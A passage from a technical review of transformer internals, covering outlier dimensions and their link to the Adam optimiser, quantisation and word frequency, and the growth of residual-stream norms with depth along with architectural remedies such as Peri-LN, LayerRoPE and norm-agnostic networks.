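Outlier dimensions are far less extreme than massive activations, but they are large at most tokens. They first attracted attention because they interfere with quantisation, which saves memory by rounding numbers to a few evenly spaced levels. The largest number determines the spacing. With 15 levels from −7 to 7 and a largest value of 20, the levels are about 2.9 apart, so every value below 1.4 in magnitude becomes zero.

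Dettmers and colleagues proposed the usual criterion for outlier dimensions in 2022. Mingjie Sun and colleagues applied it by counting a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its magnitude exceeds 6 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens, on more than 90 of 100 test sequences. They found 10 such coordinates in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, none of which had massive activations.

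A spike at two tokens out of 4,096 falls far short of the 6% requirement, so a spike coordinate would qualify only if it were also large at ordinary tokens, which it isn't in these two models. The signals may overlap in other models. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports coordinates in GPT-2 Medium that are large at every position, with the most extreme values at the first token. The 6% requirement is also looser than the idea behind it, that most tokens should have a large value in that coordinate.

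### Why no coordinate should stand out

A model would behave the same if its residual stream were rotated, so a strong feature should point in an arbitrary direction and be spread over all the coordinates. In a stream of width 1,280, a component of length 20 in a random direction adds about 20/√1,280 ≈ 0.56 to each coordinate. If the whole 20 is in one coordinate, something makes that coordinate different from the others.

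In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) of Anthropic investigated the cause of outlier dimensions. They use the term "privileged basis" for a coordinate system whose axes stand out. Their model had 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 somewhere in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens.

To avoid depending on a threshold, they measured kurtosis. For a hidden state h whose coordinates have mean μ,

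kurtosis(h) = mean of (hᵢ − μ)⁴ / (mean of (hᵢ − μ)²)²

If features point in random directions, the coordinates of a hidden state behave like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. (Excess kurtosis subtracts this 3.) Kurtosis is very sensitive to outliers because it raises each coordinate's deviation from the mean to the fourth power. If 1,279 coordinates are normal with variance 1 and the last is 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A value above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a value of 3 doesn't rule one out, because the features themselves could have normally distributed coordinates.

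The hidden states in the Anthropic model had a kurtosis far above 3. After a fixed random rotation, their kurtosis was almost exactly 3, which confirmed that the heavy tails came from the choice of axes.

The team first suspected LayerNorm, because it applies a separate gain to each coordinate. They replaced it with an RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates. The new model performed equally well and had, if anything, heavier tails.

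The second possible cause the team tested was limited numerical precision. Adding numbers of very different sizes loses digits, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But when the team randomly rotated a trained model's weights, the loss changed by less than it varies between random seeds.

They also trained one model with a single random rotation between the residual stream and all the blocks, and another with a different rotation at every point where a block reads or writes. Both performed as well as the baseline and had a residual-stream kurtosis of almost exactly 3. In the model with one shared rotation, however, the outliers reappeared when the vectors were rotated back into the blocks' own coordinates. In the other model, those coordinates showed only slight tails, mostly in early layers. Outliers therefore appear along the axes in which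 the weights are stored, and they grow large only when many layers share those axes.

### How Adam distinguishes between axes

The remaining possible cause was Adam, the optimiser that most language models use to turn gradients into weight changes. For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient (m) and its square (v), and changes the weight in proportion to m/√v. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes it in proportion to the gradient itself.

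On Adam's first step, m/√v is 1 or −1 for every weight with a nonzero gradient. A gradient of (3, 4) therefore gives a step of (1, 1), whereas SGD would move along (3, 4). If we rotate the axes so that the first lies along the gradient, the gradient becomes (5, 0) and Adam's step becomes (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the old axes. Rotating the axes therefore changes the step Adam takes on the same problem, while SGD's step stays the same.

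Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected Adam after ruling out other explanations, but did not claim to have proved its role. In 2024, Caples and Neuhaus compared Adam with SGD plus momentum by training a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD plus momentum, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam causes outlier dimensions in a very small model, but Caples and Neuhaus do not establish exactly how Adam aligns features with the axes.

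The dependence also extends beyond the residual stream to the query and key matrices. Many pairs of these matrices have the same product and so give identical attention scores. According to *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), copies of a transformer that start from different pairs with the same product remain indistinguishable under gradient descent, but Adam separates them at the first step.

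### Training without outliers

Kaul and colleagues designed an optimiser, OrthoAdam, that keeps Adam's speed without computing its steps in the model's own coordinates. It multiplies each gradient by a random rotation matrix that stays the same throughout training, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. They combined it with softmax-1, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator, as the extra score b in the gpt-oss models would if b were fixed at 0.

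The two changes separate outlier dimensions from the signals at the first token. These are the results for GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters:

| Attention and optimiser | Perplexity | First token attended to most | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, Adam | 22.9 | 52.7% | 515 | 142 |
| Softmax-1, Adam | 22.7 | 2.4% | 175 | 144 |
| Softmax, OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 42.4% | 446 | 20 |
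| Softmax-1, OrthoAdam | 22.8 | 1.9% | 10 | 7 |

The third column gives the share of pairs of head and attending token in which the first token receives the most attention. Softmax-1 removed nearly all the sinks but had no effect on the outliers at ordinary tokens. OrthoAdam removed most of those outliers but left the sinks and the first token's extreme values largely intact. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the two changes together reduced kurtosis at ordinary tokens from 352 to 3.0 without raising perplexity.

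The gains in RMSNorm can also cause outliers. All the models in the table had a single gain instead of the usual separate gain for each coordinate. In shorter runs with softmax-1, OrthoAdam gave a kurtosis of 3.0 with a single gain and 381 with separate gains, compared with 230 for Adam with separate gains. Either Adam or separate gains may therefore be enough to produce outliers. The Anthropic experiment could not reveal this because it removed the separate gains but kept Adam.

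Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, reached a similar result with Muon, an optimiser that treats a weight matrix as a whole. It writes the gradient matrix as G = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and Σ contains the strength of each, and then drops the strengths:

G = UΣVᵀ → UVᵀ

If R is a rotation, RG becomes RUVᵀ, which is the old step rotated by R. Muon therefore has no preferred axes. Park and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens:

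| Training recipe | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 11.4 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575 | 11.4 |
| Muon for everything | 361 | 11.7 |
| Muon with Adam for the embeddings, a single gain, and a learned projection next to the embeddings | 0.04 | 11.2 |

The projection is a full matrix that can redistribute outliers before they leave the embedding table. Changing only the main optimiser barely helped. Adding only the single gain or only the projection left an excess kurtosis of 67 in one case and 703 in the other. Park and colleagues infer that outliers spread through the whole network once they form anywhere in it.

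They then used the full recipe to train a model on a trillion tokens. With weights and activations rounded to 4 bits, this model averaged 35.7% on ten tests, while an Adam-trained model averaged 26.5% and scored near chance on several of them. The new model also had no massive activations, but it still had attention sinks, like the DynamicTanh model of Shangwen Sun and colleagues.

These kurtosis figures mix the effect of outlier dimensions with that of spike tokens. By the formula above, the first token of Llama 2 7B, with spikes of 2,622 and 1,547, has a kurtosis of about 2,500 even if no other coordinate stands out. A few spike tokens can therefore make a single figure for all activations very high. Kaul and colleagues avoided this in the experiment above by reporting the first token separately.

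It is less certain whether a model can give up the preferred axes without performing worse. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers worse when the parameters are rotated at random. Kaul and colleagues saw at most a slight worsening, such as the rise from 22.9 to 23.1 in the table. Muon doesn't rely on axes, so the question doesn't arise for it, and it ran at 98% of Adam's training speed, though Park and colleagues tested only one model size.

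### What rotation does not remove

A trained model can work equally well without outliers along its coordinate axes. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the hidden states of trained models, which removes the outliers without changing the output. A 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B made this way kept 99% of the original model's accuracy on tests without worked examples.

The rotation spreads the large component over many coordinates without changing its length, and every later block still receives it. Some models trained without outliers may also have a large component spread over many coordinates. In the 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2, the largest value at ordinary tokens, averaged over layers, fell from 7,051 to 132. This drop does not prove that the component became smaller, because a component of length 7,051 spread evenly over 2,000 coordinates, a plausible width for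 such a model, would have a value of about 158 in each.

*S2D* (2026) argues that the dominant directions in a trained model carry meaning, while their extreme size is mostly an artifact of the optimiser. The optimiser experiments explain why a strong direction coincides with an axis, but they do not show that the direction is useless.

### A constant that attention depends on

The tests for a non-semantic signal also apply to outlier dimensions. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) tests the dominant coordinate in a set of 1.3-billion-parameter models, some with softmax attention and some with recurrent designs, both by deleting it and by replacing it with its average over tokens. In one model, deleting the coordinate from the input to the blocks that mix information between tokens raised perplexity from 15.66 to 448.70. Replacing it with its average raised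 perplexity only to 16.89, so a constant value was enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

Deleting the coordinate only from the input to the queries and keys raised perplexity to 280.51, while deleting it only from the input to the values raised it to 16.86. The damage therefore came mostly from changes in which tokens the model attends to. A coordinate with the same value at every token can affect this through the query, where it adds a fixed vector c. This adds c·kⱼ to the score of token j, and because that amount differs between tokens, it can make a head attend more to certain kinds of token, whatever the current token is. In the keys, the constant adds the same amount to every token's score, which the softmax cancels unless the model uses rotary position encoding.

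Deleting the dominant coordinate had much less effect on the recurrent models in the same study, so dependence on such a coordinate may have more to do with softmax attention than with language modelling in general.

### Links to word frequency

Near the output, some outlier dimensions make the model more likely to predict frequent tokens. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, gave eight models 50,000 passages of 100 words from Wikipedia and recorded the last layer's hidden state from which each model predicts the next token. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median magnitude was among the top 1% of all values in that layer. This is stricter than the older criterion for how often a coordinate must be large, since it must be large on at least half of the inputs.

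They then set these coordinates to zero and measured how often each model still predicted the right token and how many different tokens it predicted.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy, zeroed | Distinct tokens, unchanged | Distinct tokens, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
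| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In the first five models, zeroing the outlier dimensions made predictions more varied and less accurate, because the models chose common words less often. With only the outlier dimensions kept, Pythia predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and was right 4.7% of the time.

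The outlier dimensions raise the scores of frequent words even where those words are wrong. When Pythia predicts "States", they still add about 5 to the score of "the", which multiplies its odds by about 150 relative to a word whose score they don't change. "States" still scores higher because the other 5,084 coordinates together add more to its score. Macocco and colleagues conclude that the outlier dimensions act like a constant term favouring common words, which the rest of the hidden state has to outweigh.

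Pythia favoured common words before most of its outlier dimensions appeared. At training step 500 it had one outlier dimension and predicted only 667 different tokens, heavily overrepresenting words such as "the" and "of". Most of the outlier dimensions appeared around steps 3,000 to 4,000, and zeroing them did serious damage only later. Training apparently moved the existing tendency to predict common words into a few coordinates.

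This account does not cover every model. In OPT and Gemma, the outlier dimensions' contributions to the scores of the favoured words roughly cancel. In StableLM, zeroing them made predictions less varied. Earlier results for BERT, which fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, also differ. Macocco and colleagues report that Puccetti and colleagues (2022) found outliers in the hidden layers that grew with the frequency of the input token, an effect that weakened in later layers. Removing them made BERT predict common words more often. The two studies used different criteria for outliers and examined different types of model and different layers, so they may describe different coordinates.

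### Links to task knowledge

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff argued in 2023 that outlier dimensions encode task-specific knowledge. They fine-tuned models on classification tasks and found that the value of a single outlier dimension could be enough to perform a task with little error. A coordinate that can do this must vary with the text. But fine-tuning trains a model to make one distinction easy to read, and a coordinate that already has a large range is a convenient place to encode it. The result therefore doesn't show that the outlier dimension encoded that distinction before fine-tuning.

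The frequency result is semantic only in a weak sense, because a constant that favours "the" reflects how common the word is in English and does not depend on the current text. However, several of Pythia's outlier dimensions also vary with the frequency of the word the model is about to predict, so they are not purely constant. Replacing each coordinate with its average in the last layer, as the study of recurrent models did for its dominant coordinate, would show how much of the accuracy depends on this variation.

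### Why unrelated tokens look alike

Researchers often compare hidden states by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A large shared coordinate can dominate this measure. Timkey and van Schijndel examined this problem in 2021 and called such coordinates "rogue dimensions".

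Take the vectors (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, −2). Their dot product is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, so their similarity is 0. Now put a 30 in front of each:

(30, 1, 2, 2) and (30, 2, 1, −2)

The dot product is 900 and each squared length is 909, so the cosine similarity is 900/909 ≈ 0.99. With the same 30 in front, even the opposite vectors (1, 2, 2) and (−1, −2, −2) have a cosine similarity of 891/909 ≈ 0.98. Subtracting the shared 30 restores the original similarities of 0 and −1.

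Several much smaller outliers can have the same effect. Suppose two tokens in a stream of width 4,096 both have the value 6, the threshold of the older criterion, in the same ten coordinates, and unrelated values of magnitude 0.2 everywhere else. The shared coordinates contribute 360 to each squared length and the rest contribute about 163, so the cosine similarity is about 360/523 ≈ 0.69. A high similarity between tokens, or between layers, is therefore poor evidence of shared content unless the comparison first subtracts the average.

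### A stable coordinate without a stable meaning

Outlier dimensions could be taken as support for a typed interface, since the same coordinates stand out in layer after layer. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) found that the dominant coordinate was the largest outlier in 54% of layers in a model with 160 million parameters and in 92% of layers in one with 290 million. When the study gave models a separate, protected channel for the information used in the final prediction, the outlier also appeared there, on the same coordinate as in the ordinary channel.

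This shows that the location is stable, but not that the coordinate means the same thing at each depth. Agreement on coordinates seems unnecessary, because the Anthropic models with a different rotation at every reading and writing point worked as well as the baseline, even though coordinate 100 of one block's input was unrelated to coordinate 100 of the next block's. Any meaning that layers share must belong to directions in the residual stream, and a direction lines up with an axis mainly because of the optimiser and the gains.

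The last layer is also partly an exception to the stability. In most of the eight models that Macocco and colleagues studied, it had many more outlier dimensions than earlier layers, and most of these were not outliers in earlier layers. A coordinate can thus be ordinary in most layers and then help to favour common words in the last one.

A truly constant coordinate would trivially satisfy the meaning condition, because it holds no information about the text that later layers could decode incorrectly. Its effect may still change with depth, since each block multiplies it by its own gain and weights.

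## Residual norm growth: why hidden states lengthen with depth and what that changes

Residual norm growth involves the whole hidden-state vector, whereas massive activations and outlier dimensions involve only a few coordinates. In most pre-norm models, the hidden state of an ordinary token is several times longer in the late layers than in the early ones. Normalisation removes this length from each block's input, but the longer the hidden state, the less a block output of a given size can turn it.

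### How fast hidden states lengthen

Researchers documented the growth in 2023 by running dozens of prompts through GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model from 2019. From layer 5 to layer 41, the hidden states of ordinary tokens grew by about 4.5% per layer. At that rate, a vector would become 8.3 times as long over 48 layers. In most of the other models they tested, hidden states also grew exponentially over many layers. In the smallest GPT-2 models the growth accelerated with depth, and in some EleutherAI models the hidden states became shorter over some layers.

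More recently, Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, measured the growth in one old model and two newer ones:

| Model | Growth over the layers studied | Growth factor per layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.3 | 1.111 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.5 | 1.077 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.4 | 1.326 |

The two columns cannot cover the same layers. At a factor of 1.326 per layer, a vector would grow more than 25,000 times longer over the 36 layers of Qwen3 8B, and it would reach the total growth in the table after between five and six layers. Growth in that model is therefore probably steep in some layers and slow in others, so a single rate fits it less well than it fits GPT2-XL.

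Spike tokens can badly distort such measurements. In the Llama 2 7B example, a spike token with a root mean square of 47.6 has a length of about 3,050, while an ordinary token at 0.2 has a length of 12.8. In a text of 100 tokens with one such spike, the average length is 43. If all the ordinary tokens doubled in length, the average would rise by only 29%. When a step-down block cancelled the spike, the average would fall even though no ordinary token had become shorter. Leaving out the first token helps, but in Llama 2 7B the first period spikes too. Using the median over tokens avoids the problem.

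*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports this kind of distortion in a study of sixteen models. The length of the first token shifted the study's depth measurements, strongly in Gemma 3 12B and in some Llama and Qwen models. The main pattern remained when the analysis gave all tokens the same length.

### What a growth rate implies about each layer's output

Suppose a layer adds a vector w to the hidden state h, and let φ be the angle between the two. Then

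‖h + w‖² = ‖h‖² + 2‖h‖‖w‖ cos φ + ‖w‖²

The middle term, called the cross term, is positive if w points partly along h, zero if the two are at right angles, and negative if w points partly against h. A hidden state becomes shorter only if the cross term is negative and larger in magnitude than ‖w‖².

Addition alone produces some growth. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent vectors are almost at right angles, so their cross terms nearly vanish and their squared lengths add up. If the embedding and every layer's output have length 1, the length after l layers is

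‖h‖ = √(1 + l)

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) derives this formula, and *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a similar argument. After 48 layers the length is 7, not far from the 8.3 that a steady 4.5% per layer would give. But square-root growth slows with depth, from 41% in the first layer to about 5% around the tenth and 1.2% around the fortieth. GPT2-XL kept up about 4.5% per layer for most of its depth, so its later layers must produce longer outputs than its earlier ones.

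How much longer depends on the angle. For a growth factor of 1.045, the formula gives the following combinations:

| Angle between the output and the hidden state | Length of the output, relative to the hidden state | Resulting turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.5% | 0° |
| 66° | 10% | 5° |
| 90° | 30% | 17° |

The same growth can therefore come from a layer that changes the hidden state's direction considerably or from one that leaves it unchanged. In GPT2-XL, the block outputs were far too short to have produced the growth at right angles to the hidden state, so they must have pointed partly along it. Part of the growth therefore only lengthened the existing vector, which has no effect on the next block's input.

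### Why later layers write longer vectors

Every block receives an input of about the same length, apart from the effect of its learned gains. If later blocks produce longer outputs, the cause must be their weights or the direction of their inputs.

In GPT2-XL's attention blocks, the evidence suggests that the weights cause the growth, since the product of each head's value and output matrices grew with depth at roughly the same rate as the attention outputs. The feed-forward blocks are harder to explain. Given random vectors of a fixed length, they produced outputs that grew with depth, and from layer 30 to layer 43 the growth rate matched that on real text. Yet no single weight matrix in these blocks grew at that rate. A rising share of active inner units over part of the depth accounts for some of the growth. The random vectors also produced much longer outputs than real hidden states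 do, so this test supports the trend but doesn't reproduce the actual sizes.

*Learning in Compact Spaces* attributes the growth mainly to the normalisation gains. Weight decay keeps the weights in the large matrices small, but developers often exempt the gains from it, so training can raise them without a weight-decay penalty.

One proposed explanation, from work on GPT2-XL, is that growth could help the model discard old information. To delete a feature, a block would have to write its exact negative. But the block's normalised input contains only the feature's share of the vector, not its absolute size, so the block cannot compute how much to subtract. It is easier to write new features slightly larger than the old ones, which reduces the old features' share of every later input.

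They offered this as a guess, and several observations limit it. Step-down blocks do cancel massive activations, perhaps because these are nearly constant and therefore predictable in size. Hidden states also became shorter in some EleutherAI models, which shows that ordinary tokens can undergo cancellation too. Finally, adding independent vectors is enough to produce square-root growth, so only faster growth needs a further explanation.

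### Reading ignores length, but writing does not

If a block's output is at right angles to the hidden state, it turns the hidden state by

θ = arctan(‖w‖ / ‖h‖)

An output of length 1 turns a hidden state of length 1 by 45 degrees, but one of length 8.3 by less than 7.

A layer can partly compensate by learning to write longer vectors, but only for the typical token at its depth. If two tokens have hidden states that point the same way but differ in length, the layer writes the same output for both. In models with 900 million parameters, Figliolia and Millidge grouped hidden states by direction and compared lengths within each group. On average, the 10th percentile was between 0.72 and 0.81 times the group's mean length, and the 90th percentile was between 1.21 and 1.30 times. An output at right angles to the hidden state and 30% as long as the group's mean would turn a hidden state of 0.75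 times the mean length by 22 degrees and one of 1.25 times by about 13 degrees.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports much more uniform lengths. In the instruction-tuned models it examined, the spread of lengths relative to their mean shrank roughly as 1/√d, so most of the variation between hidden states was in their direction. Figliolia and Millidge's models are only 928 to 1,408 coordinates wide, which may explain part of the difference.

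Variation in length becomes a message only if later layers make use of it. They could do so indirectly, with the help of a constant. If a coordinate has the same value K at every token, then after normalisation and before the gains it has the value

K / RMS(h)

which is smaller for longer hidden states. A nearly constant outlier dimension could therefore serve as a gauge of length. This shows only that the information is available. To test whether a model uses it, one could rescale every ordinary token's hidden state to the average length at its depth and check whether predictions get worse.

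### How many layers back a block depends on

As the hidden state grows, anything written early makes up a smaller share of it. At 4.5% growth per layer, that share halves about every 16 layers and falls to about a quarter after 30. Old information might eventually become too small a share to matter. The effective layer horizon is the smallest k for which a model still works about as well when each block receives only what the last k layers wrote.

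An experiment on GPT-2 XL imposed horizons of different lengths. The loss was almost 9 with the shortest horizon, compared with 3.14 for the intact model. The loss fell smoothly as the horizon grew, most steeply between 10 and 25 layers. That range is consistent with a share that halves every 16 layers. GPT-2 small, with 12 layers, appeared too shallow to have a horizon.

The method causes part of the steep fall. A horizon of 25 layers leaves the first 25 of the 48 layers with their full input, so longer horizons also restrict fewer layers. Restricting only the layers after the twentieth and comparing horizons of up to 20 would remove this problem.

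The experiment also removes constant signals along with information about the text. Without the early layers' outputs, a block loses the embedding and may lose the part of a spike token that its heads use as a sink. Replacing those outputs with their averages would show how much of the damage comes from losing information about the text.

Fading shrinks all old features in the same proportion but, unlike deletion, leaves them readable by a later head with large enough weights in the right direction. An early layer can also write a feature with a larger norm than usual, or a later layer can write it again. If features stayed readable for only a few layers, the search for connections between layers would be much narrower, but the gradual curve for GPT2-XL does not suggest a sharp limit.

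### Whether length or gains tell a layer its depth

If the hidden states of ordinary tokens lengthen steadily with depth, an observer could estimate a state's depth from its length. Srivastava and Kanan (*LayerRoPE*, 2026) go further and interpret the growth as a sign that the model has learned to encode depth. They locate this encoding in the normalisation gains, which they examined in 16 models from nine families.

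In Llama 2 7B, the gains before the feed-forward blocks rise almost steadily with depth. About 99% of coordinates follow nearly the same curve, but the remaining 1% deviate, which changes the direction of the gain vector. When Srivastava and Kanan projected the gain vectors onto a plane, successive layers traced an arc of about 143 degrees.

That angle exists only in the projection. The actual gain vectors cannot be more than 90 degrees apart if all their coordinates are positive. Projections of this type also tend to produce an arc for any series in which neighbours are similar. The pattern has exceptions too. The gains before the attention blocks show no clear relation to depth, and neither do the feed-forward gains of Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 7B.

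Even where the pattern is clear, it does not establish that layers pass each other information about depth. The gains are weights specific to each layer, so a layer doesn't need a signal to identify its position. Gains that rise with depth could just be how later blocks produce longer outputs. A depth signal would be more useful in a looped model, which runs the same layers several times. Srivastava and Kanan's method improved predictions in such a model, but they gave each layer the same depth index on every pass, so the index could not distinguish one pass from another.

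The better-supported result is that gains with a simple dependence on depth work well. LayerRoPE replaces the separate gain vectors with one shared vector for each type of position in the layer, and multiplies it in layer l, counting from zero, by

e^α · (l + 1)^β

where α and β are learned. It also rotates pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on depth. In a 134-million-parameter model, allowing a separate gain vector for every layer did not lower the loss any further. The individual layers' gains evidently contain much that one schedule can replace.

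### The curse of depth

If every layer's output had the same length, later layers would change the growing hidden state's direction less and less. Wenfang Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) call this problem the curse of depth. They argue that in pre-norm models the growing hidden states make the deepest layers behave almost like identity maps, which pass on their input unchanged. *DepthBench* (2026) notes that others call the problem "Pre-LN dilution".

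*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) tested this by training models that differed only in their number of layers, from 12 to 32. In the deeper models, the final hidden states had higher variance, and the layers were less effective and more redundant. The comparison doesn't establish that the higher variance caused the other two changes.

GPT2-XL is a reason not to assume that a long hidden state makes late layers weak. Its hidden state lengthens at a constant rate with depth, which requires layer outputs that grow along with it. A long hidden state weakens late layers if their outputs fail to grow or mostly point along the existing vector.

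Layers may also contribute little for other reasons. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth and suggests that many layers do similar work and average out one another's errors. On this account, a late layer makes a small change because it refines an existing answer. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* finds that the ratio of effective depth to number of layers differs by at most 0.018 between trained models and models with random weights, so that measure, at least, mostly reflects the arithmetic of adding vectors to a running sum.

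### Shrinking inputs and normalising outputs

Wenfang Sun and colleagues proposed LayerNorm scaling, which divides the normalised input of each block in layer l by the square root of l:

input to the block = Norm(h) / √l

Smaller inputs generally lead to smaller outputs, so the hidden state grows more slowly, but this does not necessarily give late layers more influence. In the earlier example of independent outputs of length 1, layer 48 without scaling adds a vector of length 1 to a hidden state of length 6.9 and turns it by about 8 degrees. With scaling, if each block's output shrinks in proportion to its input, layer 48 adds a vector of length 0.14 to a hidden state of length 2.3 and turns it by about 3.5 degrees.

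This calculation ignores what training does afterwards, but the results in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) point in the same direction. LayerNorm scaling did not improve the use of later layers on any of three diagnostics and seemed to concentrate computation in earlier ones. Models that started with fewer layers and had more added during training did use their depth better. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained by Srivastava and Kanan, the learned gains also largely undid the scaling. The prescribed factor falls to about 0.2 by the last of 24 layers, but with the gains included, the effective scale at the attention input never fell below about 0.75 of its first-layer value.

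Peri-LN, which Jeonghoon Kim and colleagues described in 2025, normalises both the input and the output of each block, like the sandwich normalisation in Shangwen Sun's experiments. This prevents a block from adding an arbitrarily long vector unless its output gains become large. Srivastava and Kanan report that these gains increase with depth in Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) therefore starts training with smaller output gains in deeper networks.

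Srivastava and Kanan compared these designs in models they trained themselves. The 1.3-billion-parameter models saw 107 billion tokens and the 6.7-billion-parameter models 11.7 billion:

| Design | Average accuracy on seven tests, 1.3B | Perplexity, 6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 48.0% | 12.74 |
| Peri-LN | 51.6% | 12.35 |
| LayerNorm scaling | 50.9% | 11.75 |
| LayerRoPE | 52.6% | 10.77 |

All three alternatives, including LayerNorm scaling, beat plain pre-norm, so a design can improve a model without making better use of its late layers. The larger models all used the same learning rate, and their training stopped well before the end of the planned schedule, so the differences at that size may partly reflect how fast each design learns early on.

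To test extreme depth, Srivastava and Kanan trained narrow models with a width of 128 and between 48 and 512 layers. Peri-LN and LayerNorm scaling got worse beyond 96 layers. Pre-norm stopped improving after 256 layers and was worse at 512, while LayerRoPE improved almost steadily throughout. Figliolia and Millidge blame weight decay for keeping late outputs too short in pre-norm models, but Srivastava and Kanan trained these models without it, so it can't explain why pre-norm failed here.

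### Controlling length or controlling the turn

The open-weight model Beam, which Reflection presents in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), rescales the residual stream itself. It has 52 layers and 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. If w₁ to w_n are the vectors added so far, the hidden state is

h = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n) / √n

This exactly cancels the square-root growth for independent vectors of equal length. The model can compute it step by step by shrinking the old hidden state slightly before adding each new output.

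Apart from the effect of the small constant in RMSNorm, a model with this division computes the same function in exact arithmetic as one without it. Normalisation removes any common factor from a block's input, and the division shrinks the hidden state and the block's output by the same factor, so the output turns the hidden state just as far. Any benefit must therefore come from keeping numbers in a range that computers handle accurately. Beam separately normalises its block outputs, which does change the function.

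Figliolia and Millidge control the turn directly. Their norm-agnostic network stores the length ρ of a hidden state separately from its direction u. It removes the part of a block's output that lies along u, rescales the rest to a vector n of the same length as u, and computes

h_new = ρ · (u + α·m·n)

α is a learned number for each layer, and m is a value between 0 and 1 that depends on u. Because n is at right angles to u, the hidden state turns by arctan(α·m), whatever its length. A simpler version that only multiplied each output by ρ was unstable. Early in training, the outputs pointed largely along the hidden state, so each layer multiplied the hidden state's length and the factors compounded.

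In five pairs of models with 18 to 40 layers and equal numbers of parameters, the norm-agnostic model always had a lower loss than the ordinary one, and its advantage grew considerably with depth. On the common-sense test HellaSwag, it scored 51.7% against the ordinary model's 50.8% at 18 layers, and 53.4% against 51.5% at 40. The total angle through which hidden states turned over all layers grew roughly in proportion to depth in the norm-agnostic models but began to level off in the ordinary ones. In the 18-layer pair, the norm-agnostic model's hidden states were about 1/120 as long as the ordinary model's.

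The value m is a gate that can switch off a layer's output for individual tokens, so these gains may not come from length control alone. Adding the same gate to the ordinary models would make the comparison fairer and help explain why attention sinks were much weaker in the norm-agnostic model, as they are in other gated models.

In this network, the length of the final hidden state multiplies the next-token scores, so a longer state produces a more confident prediction. An ordinary pre-norm model discards that length in its last normalisation.

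LayerRoPE also improves on pre-norm, yet its hidden states grow longer. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, their final variance was four times that of the pre-norm model, which corresponds to twice the length. LayerRoPE reduces what later blocks read and amplifies what they write, by a factor that rises 6 to 25 times from the first layer to the last. The norm-agnostic network and LayerRoPE change length in opposite directions, yet both improve predictions, especially in deep models. This is good evidence that long hidden states are not harmful in themselves. Both designs control how much each layer writes relative to the existing hidden state.

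### Replacing the running sum

Other designs change the running sum itself. *Attention Residuals* (2026), by the Kimi Team, replaces it with a learned weighting of earlier layers' outputs. Srivastava and Kanan explain that ordinary residual connections weight every earlier output equally, which can make the hidden state's length grow in proportion to the number of layers, and that the learned weighting keeps the length bounded. A late layer can then give a large weight to an early output whose share of an ordinary residual stream would have shrunk.

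Hyper-connections, introduced by Zhu and colleagues in 2025, widen the residual stream into several parallel streams that the model mixes at each layer. The model can in principle keep old information in one stream and write new information to another, so the old information need not fade as new outputs accumulate. Unrestricted mixing could amplify a signal at every layer, so Xie and colleagues proposed a constrained version that preserves the signal's size.

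## Whether the stages seen across depth are produced by these signals

Massive activations appear and disappear at particular layers, and most attention sinks do so with them. Many researchers think language models work in stages, with early, middle and late layers doing different jobs. The signals could cause these stages or only coincide with them. They could also distort the measurements, so that a model seems to have a stage it lacks.

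### Four stages and three phases

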